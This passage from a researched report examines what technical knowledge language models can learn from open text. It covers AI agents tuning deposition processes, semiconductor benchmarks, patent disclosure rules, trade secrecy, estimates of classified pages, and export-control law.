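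The best human player, a senior engineer, needed about $105,000. Three search algorithms that started with no knowledge of etching beat that figure in fewer than 5 percent of their attempts. The engineers did better early because they knew which settings to change, while the algorithms were more efficient at the end, when the remaining adjustments were small. When an expert started the search and an algorithm finished it, the cost fell by about half.

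Unlike those algorithms, a language model has at least been trained on textbooks, so it might supply some of the engineer's early judgement. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested this on atomic layer deposition, which grows a film by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn. Each gas reacts until it has covered the surface and then stops. The task is to find the shortest pulses that cover the surface.

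In the simplest version of his simulated reactor, growth per cycle as a share of its maximum is

(1 − e^(−k₁t₁))(1 − e^(−k₂t₂)) / (1 − e^(−(k₁t₁ + k₂t₂))),

where t₁ and t₂ are the lengths of the two pulses in seconds, and k₁ and k₂ describe how fast each gas reacts. With k₁ = 5 and k₂ = 4, two pulses of 0.2 seconds give 42 percent of the maximum, and two pulses of one second give 98 percent.

Agents based on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 models chose the pulses and adjusted them based on the resulting growth. They reported success in 199 of 200 runs, usually after 5 to 26 simulated experiments. But their settings varied considerably between runs, and some were not good. When GPT-5 started from short pulses on a slow-reacting process, its final settings averaged only 86 percent of the maximum growth. In a real reactor, stopping that early would tend to leave the film uneven.

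The agents knew the principle of the process, which is in textbooks, and could find reasonable settings by experiment. But they had only two settings to adjust, and the simulator did not include faulty valves or neighbouring steps. Newer models may also choose more consistently.

*VPEvolve* (2026) studies a task closer to factory work. Light blurs small shapes as it prints them, so engineers distort the mask to compensate, using software that follows a recipe. *VPEvolve* gave a language model process manuals, tools for examining the layout, and feedback from commercial software, and let it edit the recipe over ten evaluations per case. The paper reports improvements, but its test cases come from FreePDK45, not from a process that a factory uses. The model also needed the manuals, so the result is better evidence of what it can do with closed documents than of what it already knew.

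### What models know from open text

Few researchers have tested models' knowledge of chip manufacturing, and the tests cover published science, not factory practice. In *Benchmarking large language models for materials synthesis* (2024), Yanguas-Gil, Dearing and colleagues asked GPT-4o open-ended questions about atomic layer deposition, and human experts graded the answers. The model got a passing grade overall, but 36 percent of questions received at least one below-average score. Newer models would probably do better.

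*FAB-Bench* (Qian, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that gives models text from more than 150 conference papers, more than 70 patents and a set of industry standards. The team, at the company FutureFab.AI, had a language model write more than 1,300 questions about these documents, selected 200 and used a model to mark the answers. Three models scored between 0.47 and 0.69 out of 1 when given about 4,000 tokens of text, and all three scored about 0.87 when given 28,000.

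The team attributes the low scores to how little the models know unaided, and the spread in scores to differences in their knowledge. This is doubtful, because models given less text to read also had a lower limit on answer length. The team didn't test the models without documents, so the results can't show what the models had learned in training.

One of its questions shows that a model can answer wrongly even when the text it is given contains the answer. The question asked what voltage is used to etch ruthenium, a metal, in short pulses. The correct range, from a patent, was 600 to 1,200 volts, but the supplied text also described a continuous version of the process that uses 60 to 100 volts. One model gave the correct range. The other two answered 50 to 150 volts and 10 to 50 volts.

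Additional training on specialist text seems to help. *SemiKong* (2024) describes a model that the software companies Aitomatic and FPT Software built with Tokyo Electron by training an existing model further on semiconductor texts. They say it outperformed larger general models on manufacturing and design tasks, though they had an interest in the result. (The chip designer Nvidia has also trained models on its own internal files, but those mainly concern design.)

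None of these tests covers the settings of a real production line, because the test writers would need the answers, which are trade secrets. On present evidence, a model trained on open text can probably explain what each step does and suggest a plausible range for many settings. A factory could check those ranges against its own recipe but would have little reason to share the result.

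## What do patents reveal and what do they withhold?

Manufacturers publish some of what they know because inventors must describe an invention publicly to patent it. In return, the patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling the invention, usually until 20 years after the application. Patent offices normally publish the description 18 months after the application, so competitors can read it long before they are free to use the invention.

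### What an inventor has to disclose

The main disclosure rule, enablement, requires a description clear and complete enough for a person with ordinary skill in the field to make and use the invention. The description may leave some experimenting to the reader, within limits. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court struck down claims to a whole class of antibodies because Amgen had described only 26 of them and left other firms to find the rest by trial and error.

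Enablement requires inventors to disclose a version that works, but not the best one. American law therefore also requires them to disclose the way of carrying out the invention that they consider best, a rule called best mode. USPTO's *The Best Mode Requirement*, part of the manual for US patent examiners, explains that inventors may not disclose their second-best version and keep the best for themselves.

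U.S. patent law still requires inventors to disclose the best way they know of carrying out their invention, called the "best mode", but since September 16, 2011 courts have had no power to cancel a patent for breaking this rule. Congress made the change partly to protect foreign inventors, whose own countries generally have no such rule. Examiners hardly enforce it either, since their manual tells them to assume that an application includes the best mode unless they have evidence to the contrary. Such evidence usually emerged in lawsuits between companies, which now have little reason to look for it. *The Pseudo-Elimination of Best Mode* concludes that the 2011 Act practically abolished the rule.

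A patent can meet every legal requirement and still leave out most of what a factory needs. According to the USPTO, it doesn't have to be a production specification or include a worked example, and a preferred range of conditions can satisfy the requirement to disclose the best mode. Inventors tend to file early because the patent generally goes to whoever applies first, and they can't add new material after filing, so the description leaves out most of what a firm learns once production starts.

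### What one grommet patent left out

In *Chemcast Corporation v. Arco Industries Corporation* (1990), the Federal Circuit, the US appeal court for patent cases, described how a wide range in a patent concealed the hardness the inventor actually used. In the 1970s Phillip Rubright, the founder of Chemcast, designed a grommet (a plug that seals a hole in sheet metal) for Oldsmobile cars, with a soft base and a harder part that locked it in place. His patent claimed a locking part with a hardness of more than 70 on the Shore A scale, which engineers use for rubber and other soft materials. The patent's description suggested resins such as polyurethane or PVC.

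The only material Rubright had in mind was a PVC compound with a hardness of about 75 on the Shore D scale, which is for rigid plastics. That is harder than the A scale can measure, since 100 on the A scale corresponds to only 58 on the D scale. His supplier, Reynosol, had spent 750 hours developing the compound, considered the formula a trade secret and sold it only to Chemcast. The patent gave neither the hardness nor the names of the compound and its supplier.

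When Chemcast sued a competitor for infringing its grommet patent, the courts ruled the claim invalid because nobody could have worked out from the patent which material the inventor, Rubright, preferred. A skilled reader could probably still have made a working grommet, since at least eight other companies could have formulated a suitable PVC.

The court expected the inventor to name only the supplier and the compound, since he didn't know the formula. Even if the patent had fully complied, a reader would still have had to persuade Reynosol to sell the compound or pay someone to develop another. If the case came up today, the competitor couldn't use the best-mode defence.

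The USPTO manual cites another case in which the inventors of a laser did not disclose how they brazed its parts (joined them with melted metal). Their method contradicted the published advice on that metal, so a reader who relied on the literature would have gotten this step wrong.

### Patents or secrecy

A firm can also keep its invention secret instead of patenting it. Secrecy has no end date, but it doesn't protect against a rival who discovers the same thing independently or learns it by taking the product apart. As de Rassenfosse (2025) explains in *What Proportion of Knowledge is Patented?*, patents therefore suit products, which competitors can buy and examine, better than manufacturing processes, which happen out of their sight.

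Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh (2000) surveyed 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories in the early 1990s. Around the same time, other researchers surveyed 604 of Europe's largest industrial firms.

| Share of innovations (percent) | Products | Processes |
|---|---|---|
| US laboratories applied for a patent | 49 | 31 |
| Large European firms applied for a patent | 36 | 25 |
| US laboratories considered patents effective protection | 35 | 23 |
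| US laboratories considered secrecy effective protection | 51 | 51 |

These are managers' estimates, and they are over thirty years old. A different method gives an even lower share. Of 2,800 products that won an American technology award between 1977 and 2004, only about 10 percent had patents, although the true share could be higher if researchers failed to match some products to their patents.

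Newer US surveys ask companies how much they value each kind of protection, but don't separate products from processes. NCSES's *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies* covers companies that performed or funded research and development in 2022.

| Industry | Patents "very important" (percent) | Trade secrets "very important" (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 28.1 | 45.5 |
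| Pharmaceuticals | 59.2 | 64.7 |
| Machinery | 37.9 | 43.4 |
| Semiconductors and other components | 31.1 | 48.9 |
| Primary metals | 19.2 | 60.0 |
| Food | 14.0 | 42.5 |

The gap is widest in metals, where a buyer can analyse a finished bar but can't see how the mill melted, rolled and heat-treated it. In the NCSES results for 2018, both shares were higher, at 31.3 percent for patents and 51.7 percent for trade secrets, but their ratio was about the same.

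Most companies do no research, and most of those have no use for patents. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Innovation and Appropriability*, analysed census surveys from 2008 to 2015 that represent all but the smallest American businesses. Around 95 percent of firms considered ordinary patents unimportant, but the firms that patent, fewer than 2 percent of the total, account for over 90 percent of private research spending. So the firms that do most industrial research use patents, though not for everything they invent.

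Many firms use both patents and trade secrets, often for the same product. A steelmaker can patent an alloy and keep its furnace schedule secret. Among companies with 25,000 or more employees in the 2022 survey, 58 percent rated patents very important and 67 percent rated trade secrets very important. How much firms rely on each also depends on the law. *Secrecy and Patents* examines the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that strengthened protection for secrets in the US states that adopted it. The paper reports 38.6 percent fewer patents a year after the Act took effect, with smaller differences in later years.

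### What readers learn from patents

Critics of the patent system doubt that engineers learn much from patents. Lawyers draft them in broad terms, and American firms have a reason not to read them, since courts can triple damages for deliberate infringement. Lisa Ouellette, a law professor at Stanford, surveyed nanotechnology researchers and published the results in 2012 and 2017. Most respondents had read patents. In the first survey, about 60 percent of those who read them for scientific rather than legal reasons had found useful technical information. However, people who find patents useful may have been more likely to reply, and a patent can be useful while leaving out much of what a reader needs to reproduce the invention.

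Before the internet, most Americans had to visit a special library to search patents, and the patent office added many such libraries between 1975 and 1997. Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger (2021) found that patenting near the new libraries rose by about 18 percent relative to areas that had only ordinary government document libraries. The effect disappeared after patents went online. The libraries may also have taught people how to apply for patents, in which case part of the increase reflects more applications rather than more invention.

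For applications filed from late November 2000, the US patent office began publishing most descriptions after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent, which brought publication forward by about two years. Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu (2023) compared American patents with unaffected European patents on the same inventions. After the change, the American patents received more citations, and sooner, though citations are an imperfect sign of learning because lawyers and examiners add many of them. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications, perhaps because they could see earlier what rivals had already invented.

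### The seized German patents

During the First World War, the US government used the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 to seize a large number of US chemical patents from German companies, which dominated the world market for dyes and many drugs. In 1919 it sold about 4,500 of them for roughly $250,000 to the Chemical Foundation, which licensed them to American firms. The German companies had no wish to help those firms.

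A licence removed the legal obstacle, but the firms still had to make the process work. DuPont's first batches of synthetic indigo reportedly came out green. Sterling, a drug company, bought Bayer's American business at auction in 1918. The purchase included patents for dozens of medicines, but Sterling struggled to make many of them. In 1923 its subsidiary Winthrop agreed to give Bayer half its profits in return for technical help.

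In the early 1920s DuPont hired people who already had the knowledge, recruiting four Bayer chemists at high salaries. Dutch officials seized a trunk of technical documents the group was taking out of Germany, and German authorities accused the chemists of industrial espionage, but all four reached the United States.

Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena (2012) used nearly 130,000 chemical patents to study the effects over the following two decades. They compared narrow fields of chemistry where American firms had licensed German patents with fields where they hadn't. American inventors' patenting rose by about 20 percent more in the licensed fields, and the effect was strongest in the 1930s. The comparison can't separate the value of the descriptions from that of permission to use them, or from what firms learned through production and from hired chemists. But if the descriptions alone had been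 enough, the increase should have come sooner.

### Patents under secrecy orders

The US government can also prevent an inventor from publishing. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office issues a secrecy order if a defence agency decides that disclosure would harm national security. The order blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention without permission. It lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely.

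About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s, up from about 5,100 in 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group. The patent office receives some 600,000 applications a year, so the orders withhold a tiny share of patents, though possibly an important one. Some cover government-funded work that would be classified anyway.

The best evidence on the effects of secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the US patent office issued them on about 11,000 applications in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders largely kept the technology out of public view, but also held back commercial products and later inventions. He also found that firms moved their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960.

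### Patents as training text

Patent offices have published well over 100 million documents worldwide, although many are versions of one invention filed in several countries. The United States granted its 12 millionth patent in June 2024. At 10,000 tokens each, 12 million patents would total 120 billion tokens, or a little over 1 percent of the cleaned data pool for Olmo 3. Many patents describe inventions that nobody sold. NCSES's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* cites an analysis of patents linked to the Defense Department and a federal research programme for small businesses, which found evidence of commercialisation for only 21.5 percent of them.

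Developers can download patents in bulk, but some corpora contain only a small share of them. Jesse Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that Google Patents was the largest source in C4, an English corpus filtered from one Common Crawl archive. It supplied about half a percent of C4's 156 billion tokens, equivalent to roughly 80,000 complete patents. Some of that text was machine-translated or badly recognised from scans.

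The Pile, a corpus released in 2020 and used to train many open models, included only the background sections of US patents, which explain the problem and earlier solutions. It left out the detailed descriptions, where inventors specify materials and temperatures. Later corpora may include the full text, but almost half of new applications go to China's patent office, and filters that keep only English text remove those without a translation.

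Chemistry is a good test of what models can learn from the full text of patents, because software can extract individual reactions from it. Philippe Schwaller and colleagues (2019) trained a model on hundreds of thousands of reactions from US patents. Given the ingredients, it predicted the main product correctly in more than 90 percent of test cases. In 2021 Schwaller and others tried to predict how much of the product each reaction would give. Their model explained less than a fifth of the variation in patent data, compared with about 95 percent in a uniform set of laboratory experiments that covered only one type of reaction. Patents record results from thousands of chemists working under different conditions, and often omit details that affect the amount.

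Some experiments described in patents never took place. US rules allow inventors to include predicted results, which they are supposed to write in the present tense ("the mixture is heated"). Janet Freilich, a law professor, estimates that about 17 percent of the examples in US chemistry and biology patents are predictions. When she and Ouellette checked 100 scientific publications that cited such patents, nearly all described the predictions as real results. A model trained on both the patents and the publications could easily make the same mistake.

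Even genuine figures in patents are often ranges. The patent behind the ruthenium question in FAB-Bench gave 600 to 1,200 volts. A model that had learned this range could rule out 60 volts, but an engineer would still have to run wafers to find the right voltage for her machine.

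## How much is classified or barred from publication by export law?

The roughly 6,000 inventions under patent secrecy orders are a tiny part of what the US government keeps from the public. Officials also classify millions of documents a year, and export law stops companies and universities from sharing some unclassified technical information with foreigners. Nobody knows how much text these rules cover, and the government no longer publishes some of the figures that outsiders relied on to estimate it.

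### Galison's estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, who concluded in *Removing Knowledge* (2004) that the classified literature was five to ten times as large as the open literature that reaches libraries.

Galison started with counts of classification decisions from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system. An original decision makes information secret for the first time. A derivative decision marks a new document as secret because it draws on classified information or because a written guide requires it. In 2001 agencies reported 260,678 original decisions and 32.8 million derivative ones. Galison assumed ten pages per decision, which gives 330 million pages a year. At that rate, the total over the 25 years from 1978 would be about 8 billion pages.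 If the yearly number had instead risen steadily from zero, the total would be about 4 billion.

The Library of Congress held about 7.5 billion pages, so the stock of classified pages was about the size of one very large library. The higher ratio comes from comparing growth and numbers of people. Harvard's libraries added about 60 million pages in 2001, while the stock of classified pages grew by a net 250 million. About four million Americans held security clearances, eight times the number of college professors.

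Both comparisons are weak. Harvard buys only a selection of what publishers produce. If publishers worldwide had issued a million titles that year, with Galison's 300 pages per volume, the total would have been 300 million pages, about as many as American officials classified. Clearance holders include soldiers, guards and electricians, many of whom write little, and Galison acknowledges that professors aren't the only people who produce open knowledge.

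He also offers a check based on cost, but the arithmetic is wrong. He arrives at 7.5 billion pages from the $5.5 billion a year that the government spent on protecting classified documents and the Energy Department's cost of 30 cents per document. Dividing the first cost by the second gives about 18 billion documents, or 183 billion pages at ten pages each. That would be 24 Libraries of Congress, which supports his conclusion much better than the printed figure does. But the corrected total isn't credible either, because the cost of secrecy goes well beyond storing paper. Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, part of a handbook for Energy Department classifiers, also lists clearance investigations, physical security and the extra expense of making secret hardware.

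The 25-year total also depends on the assumed length of a document. Galison used ten pages, a figure from a 1996 Energy Department analysis. A government commission had estimated three pages in 1994, which would lower the total to about 2.5 billion pages.

At the other extreme, Galison writes that some people suspected a trillion pages, though he thought this might be too many. He equates a trillion pages with 200 Libraries of Congress, but at 7.5 billion pages each it would be 133. (He may have been thinking only of the library's books, which would give 185.)

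### The estimates in tokens

The table converts these totals at 400 tokens per page and compares them with Epoch's estimate of 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl.

| Estimate | Pages (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | Share of Common Crawl (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pages per decision, 1978 to 2003 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ten pages per decision, 1978 to 2003 | 8 | 3 | 2.5 |
| The same, continued to 2026 | 19 | 8 | 6 |
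| Cost check, recalculated | 183 | 73 | 56 |
| Highest guess | 1,000 | 400 | 310 |

The third row assumes 50 million decisions a year after 2003, close to the last published counts, and ignores declassification. The resulting estimate is probably too high, since many recent decisions concern emails, which are rarely ten pages long. Galison's own 8 billion pages would equal about a third of the cleaned data pool for Olmo 3.

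The highest guess is more plausible for data than for text. An official advisory board estimated in 2012 that a single intelligence agency produced about a petabyte of classified data every 18 months. A petabyte of text would be 250 trillion tokens, nearly twice the size of Common Crawl. But much of what intelligence agencies collect is images, recordings and sensor readings, so the byte count overstates the amount of text, as it does for a bank.

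Galison's comparison is also out of date. He compared secrets with libraries, but the indexed web now holds the equivalent of about 1.3 trillion pages, some 160 times his 8 billion. If "the open literature" means everything a crawler can read, it is probably much larger than the classified text of the United States. Other governments' secrets would add to the classified total, but by an unknown amount.

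### Copies, needless secrets and unreviewed science

Even a correct page count would overstate how much knowledge is missing, partly because classified documents repeat each other. In 2017 agencies reported 58,501 original decisions, which classify new information, and 49 million derivative ones, which reuse information already classified, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The ratio is about 840 derivative decisions for each original one.

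This ratio exaggerates the repetition, though. The reporting form, the Information Security Oversight Office's *Standard Form 311* (2016), excluded copies and treated documents as derivative if officials classified them by following a guide. A report on a new missile test would therefore count as derivative even if every measurement in it were new.

The reported number of derivative classification decisions rose from 22.9 million in fiscal 2007, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, to 54.7 million in fiscal 2009, according to the National Coalition for History. Much of the increase came from a change in how agencies counted electronic documents. The State Department's inspector general also found faults in that department's count, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

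Counts of classified documents can be inflated. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes an agency that claimed to have created hundreds of classified documents. Inspectors found that most were replies to emails or forwarded messages.

Many classified pages probably don't need to be secret. According to the National Archives, agencies reviewed 248,413 pages on request in fiscal 2016 and released 47 percent in full and 37 percent in part. People who are refused can appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) notes that the panel had upheld agencies' decisions in full only 7 percent of the time. These results don't show what share of all secrets is unnecessary, since requesters choose which documents to ask for, and a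 page that deserved protection in 1970 may be harmless now.

Some classified science is also less reliable than published science, because fewer people have checked it. Quist argues that secrecy leads scientists to duplicate work, hides errors from their peers and keeps fields from borrowing each other's ideas. He cites a claim that the United States extended its lead in microwave electronics and computing after it released wartime research in 1946. Galison lists secret projects that failed, such as the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft, which cost $2.7 billion. Neither Quist nor Galison compares the failure rates of secret and open projects, so these cases show only that secrecy can keep a bad idea from being challenged.

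Other examples suggest secret research can be well ahead of open research. In the late 1960s, American satellites built to watch for Soviet nuclear tests picked up bursts of gamma rays from deep space. Astronomers elsewhere learned of them only in 1973, when the scientists at Los Alamos published their findings. Gamma-ray bursts then became a major subject of astrophysics. Galison also writes of radio astronomers who discovered that intelligence agencies had long known important things about the astronomers' best instruments.

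### What the oversight office still counts

ISOO has not reported government-wide totals of classification decisions since fiscal 2017, because the agencies' data was too inconsistent to be useful. Its 2018 report also dropped the number of pages reviewed for declassification and the total cost of the classification system, which had reached $18.39 billion the year before.

In its report for fiscal 2024, the office counted 1,661 officials authorized to make original classification decisions, down from about 4,100 in 2001. It also counted the equivalent of 1,384 full-time declassification staff, 539 of whom handled public requests for records. Agencies still report some costs, but the office doesn't trust the figures. Reported spending on security clearance investigations was $1.5 billion in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the office can't tell whether the spending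 changed or the accounting did. Mark Bradley, a former director of the office, said in Federal News Network's *Agencies with classified data seek automation to get ahead of digital records* that nobody in the government could state the full cost.

Inspectors also examined 161 classified documents and found errors in 34 percent. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the figure measures paperwork mistakes, not over-classification.

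The paper backlog, though large for the reviewers, would add little to a training corpus. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* cites an Air Force notice from August 2026 that put "the department's" paper backlog, which could mean the Air Force's or the whole Pentagon's, at about 140 million pages. At 400 tokens per page, that would be about 56 billion tokens, equal to 0.6 percent of the cleaned pool for Olmo 3. Some years earlier, the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, reported a backlog at the National Archives of about 400 million pages more than 25 years old.

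The government hopes software will help. According to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the CIA demonstrated its own declassification tools in July 2025, and a university-based research laboratory was testing AI models on real records. On October 5, 2026, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a pilot of an Air Force system called ACME. ACME has 180 days to provide limited automated classification, and if it works, it will become the Pentagon's single reference for original classification decisions. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported on the rollout on November 24. The system might reduce over-classification by making decisions more consistent, but it could also lead to more secrets by making classification faster.

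US rules require agencies to declassify historically valuable records automatically after 25 years unless an exemption applies. Records from the September 11 attacks reach that limit at the end of 2026, and the board wants priority for a 7,000-word summary of presidential intelligence briefings and 17 interview transcripts. The exemptions include information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction or weaken a current American weapon system, so declassification releases far more diplomatic history than engineering. The National Archives' *NARA and Declassification* lists the highlights of one 2026 release, which included files on Vietnam and Cambodia and papers from the US mission to the United Nations.

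### Subjective and objective secrets

Page counts also don't separate the two types of secret that people who classify information distinguish. The physicist Louis Ridenour described them in 1945, and Quist's handbook takes up his distinction in *Subjective and Objective Secrets*. Subjective secrets are things people have decided, such as when to invade, while objective secrets are facts of nature or pieces of engineering that others could work out for themselves.

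| | Subjective secret | Objective secret |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The time and place of an invasion | How many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits |
| Length | A few words | Usually long reports |
| Who can understand it | Almost anyone | Mainly specialists |
| Whether outsiders can work it out | No, they have to steal it or be told | Yes, with the right skills and equipment |
| Whether its holder can change it | Yes, even at the last moment | No, if it is a fact of nature |
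| How long it stays secret | Usually briefly | Possibly for decades |

Ridenour told a Senate committee in 1946 that if he thought of a number and kept it to himself, nobody could discover it. But if he refused to reveal how much uranium a bomb needs, he said, he would only be forcing others to find out without his help.

Weapon designs and manufacturing methods fall between the two. Engineers can usually exploit the same fact of nature in several ways, so a rival may arrive at a different design, and both can keep improving theirs. The handbook groups this technical information with objective secrets because it is also long, specialised and open to rediscovery. Trade secret law makes a similar distinction, protecting a production process but not the launch date of a new product.

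General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime atomic bomb project, told Congress in 1945 that its secrets fell into three classes. Some were scientific facts that had never really been secret. Others were solutions to hundreds of practical problems, such as purifying metals, which other countries could solve with enough time and money. The largest class was the skill of American workers and managers. Much of that skill would have been tacit knowledge, which could not have been written down in a classified report.

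The distinction affects what a model could recover on its own. A model cannot work out by reasoning which of several possible dates a general chose for a battle, though the date has little practical use once the battle is over. With objective secrets, a model can use published science to narrow the possibilities, and someone with a laboratory can test them, but the experiments are still slow. No official count shows how classified pages divide between the two types.

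Officials who classify information find it hard to separate what is secret from what is public. In 1950, American scientists were allowed to say that a neutron striking certain nuclei might release a gamma ray, but not how likely this was. Between 1946 and 1952, officials gradually released information about one method of enriching uranium, starting with the basic physics and ending with engineering designs for single units. By then, Galison writes, the main secret left was which plant the machines belonged to. He argues that attempts to cut individual facts out of science are bound to fail, because so much other knowledge depends on them. If he is right, a model trained on what is public would learn a good deal about the subject, though it might still lack the numbers needed for a working design.

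### Technical data under export law

Publishing a document can be illegal even if it isn't classified. Two sets of American regulations treat information about weapons and other sensitive goods as an export itself. The older is the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The other, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), mainly covers goods with both civilian and military uses.

| | ITAR | EAR |
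|---|---|---|
| Run by | State Department | Commerce Department |
| Items covered | Weapons, military equipment and some spacecraft | Goods with civilian and military uses, and less sensitive military items |
| Information covered | What someone needs to design, make, operate, repair or modify an item | What someone needs to develop, produce or use an item |
| Published information | Exempt, but the State Department expects approval before first publication | Exempt |
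| Fundamental research | Exempt at accredited US universities | Exempt if researchers intend to publish and are free to do so |
| Which country a foreign reader counts as | Every country of citizenship or permanent residence | The most recent one |

The ITAR and the EAR both define controlled information broadly. The ITAR calls it technical data and the EAR calls it technology, and it can be a drawing, a repair manual, a set of instructions or a spoken explanation. For many items, though, the EAR controls only the information that gives the product its controlled performance. A chipmaker's recipe can be both a trade secret and controlled technology, in which case the firm couldn't lawfully send it to some countries even if it wanted to.

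The exemption for published information covers books, journals, open conferences, published patents and, under the EAR, websites that anyone can visit. Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A 1985 presidential directive says that if the government must control such research, it should do so only by classifying it. A university loses the fundamental research exemption if it accepts a contract that lets the sponsor forbid publication, though a sponsor may still check a draft for its own trade secrets. Production methods don't qualify as fundamental research because firms ordinarily keep them to themselves. The exemptions therefore allow scientists to publish their research but restrict manufacturing detail, which firms also tend to keep out of patents and journals for commercial reasons.

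Sharing controlled information with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, although permanent residents are exempt. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, partly because he had let graduate students from China and Iran work with technical data from an Air Force drone project. He received a four-year prison sentence. The data came from a contract that restricted its release, though Roth argued that the work was research and that no finished weapon existed.

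Military research reports carry a letter that shows who may read them. Anyone may read a report marked A, but those marked B to F are open only to groups such as government agencies, defence contractors or readers approved by the sponsoring office. These reports are often unclassified and can contain test results and dimensions that a journal article leaves out. Many also carry the label "controlled unclassified information", which agencies use for material they want to protect but can't classify. In CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*, a former contractor said the usual advice was to apply the label when in doubt. The label alone doesn't allow an agency to refuse a public request for a document. In June 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to change that for records about defence vulnerabilities.

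Public reports can also become restricted. In March 2013 NASA took its public database of technical reports offline after a congressman complained that it might contain export-controlled documents, then restored it in stages after reviewing the files. A crawler that had visited earlier could have kept copies of the reports.

No agency publishes a count of the pages that export law covers. Most are probably in the files of manufacturers and defence contractors, which the rough estimate for company documents (36 to 1,100 trillion tokens) already includes. Other countries have similar rules. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their control lists, and its guidelines also exempt published information and basic scientific research.

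### Self-censorship and a fight over code

Some information is missing because its authors withheld it before any official told them to. In early 1940 a few American physicists began to withhold papers on nuclear fission for fear of helping Germany, and by midyear the practice was well established. According to Galison, this silence had a large effect, since German scientists spent the war trying to build a reactor with scarce heavy water when graphite would have served them better. Some historians think it mattered less, because German army researchers knew that purer graphite might work but thought it would cost too much.

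In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

The evidence on export law is mostly testimony. Congress put commercial satellites under the ITAR in 1999. At a National Academies workshop in 2007, space scientists described leaving foreign students off projects and avoiding technical discussions with foreign colleagues. Scientists who had adapted without trouble had less reason to speak up. Nobody has counted the papers researchers never wrote or the details they cut, and a count would be difficult because an author who leaves out a number to be safe has no reason to mention it.

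A dispute over encryption tested whether the government could require a licence to publish. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption method he had devised and its source code. The department replied that the method was a munition and he needed a licence. It also required a licence to export another program's source code on a floppy disk, though anyone could export the same code in a printed book. Bernstein sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it, and in 1999 an appeal panel agreed by two votes to one.

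The full appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Before it could rule, the government relaxed its controls on published encryption code, so the case never set a binding precedent. It did show that the exemption for published information depends partly on policy, and that officials have sometimes treated digital text more strictly than the same text on paper.

### What this means for AI developers

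Neither set of regulations was written with language models in mind, so lawyers have to reason from the general definitions. Collecting lawfully public text is the easy case, because published information is exempt whether a person or a program reads it.

Training on controlled documents is much harder. If a defence contractor gave a developer its drawings, every foreign engineer who could open the files might need a licence, and so might any transfer to a data centre abroad. If the finished model reproduced a controlled dimension for a user overseas, the developer might have exported that information. A company can avoid much of this by keeping both the documents and the model on a restricted network.

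A crawler may also pick up controlled data that somebody posted without permission. In 2015 the State Department proposed a rule that would have kept such data controlled for anyone who knew it had been released without permission, but the department left that rule out when it revised its definitions in 2016.

Export law is least settled on AI outputs. A model that repeats a published paper is passing on exempt information, but if it combines fifty public papers into a detailed new design for a controlled part, the design may not be exempt, because nobody has published it. Under the EAR, the user could generally make the design exempt by posting it publicly online. Under the ITAR, the State Department would expect the user to ask permission first. The ITAR also restricts helping foreigners to design or make weapons, and the department has held that this can apply even when the help draws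 only on public information. It is unclear whether an automated answer would count as help, or whose help it would be.

In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that a company renting out computing power is generally not the exporter of what its customers produce with it. A chatbot company could argue the same about what its users produce, but the comparison is imperfect because a model supplies knowledge as well as computing power.

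The Commerce Department has also tried to control the models themselves. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights (parameters) of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Models whose weights were already public were exempt. The rule was based on what a model could do, and applied whether or not its training data had included anything secret. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

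Nuclear weapons fall under a stricter law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers all data on their design, whoever produces it, so a design idea is classified from the moment someone writes it down. Galison points out that he could technically break the law by possessing a page he had just written. By the same reasoning, a model's output could be classified even if all its training documents were public.

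## How does secret material get into public text?

Export law and classification don't always keep a document off the web. Some people leak restricted documents on purpose, and others post them carelessly or release them by mistake. A persistent outsider can also sometimes work out a secret from published facts.

### Deliberate leaks

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave about 251,000 State Department cables and several hundred thousand military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. Newspapers first printed selected cables with sensitive names removed, but by September 2011 all the cables were online unredacted. A military court sentenced Manning to 35 years in prison, and she served about seven before President Obama shortened the sentence.

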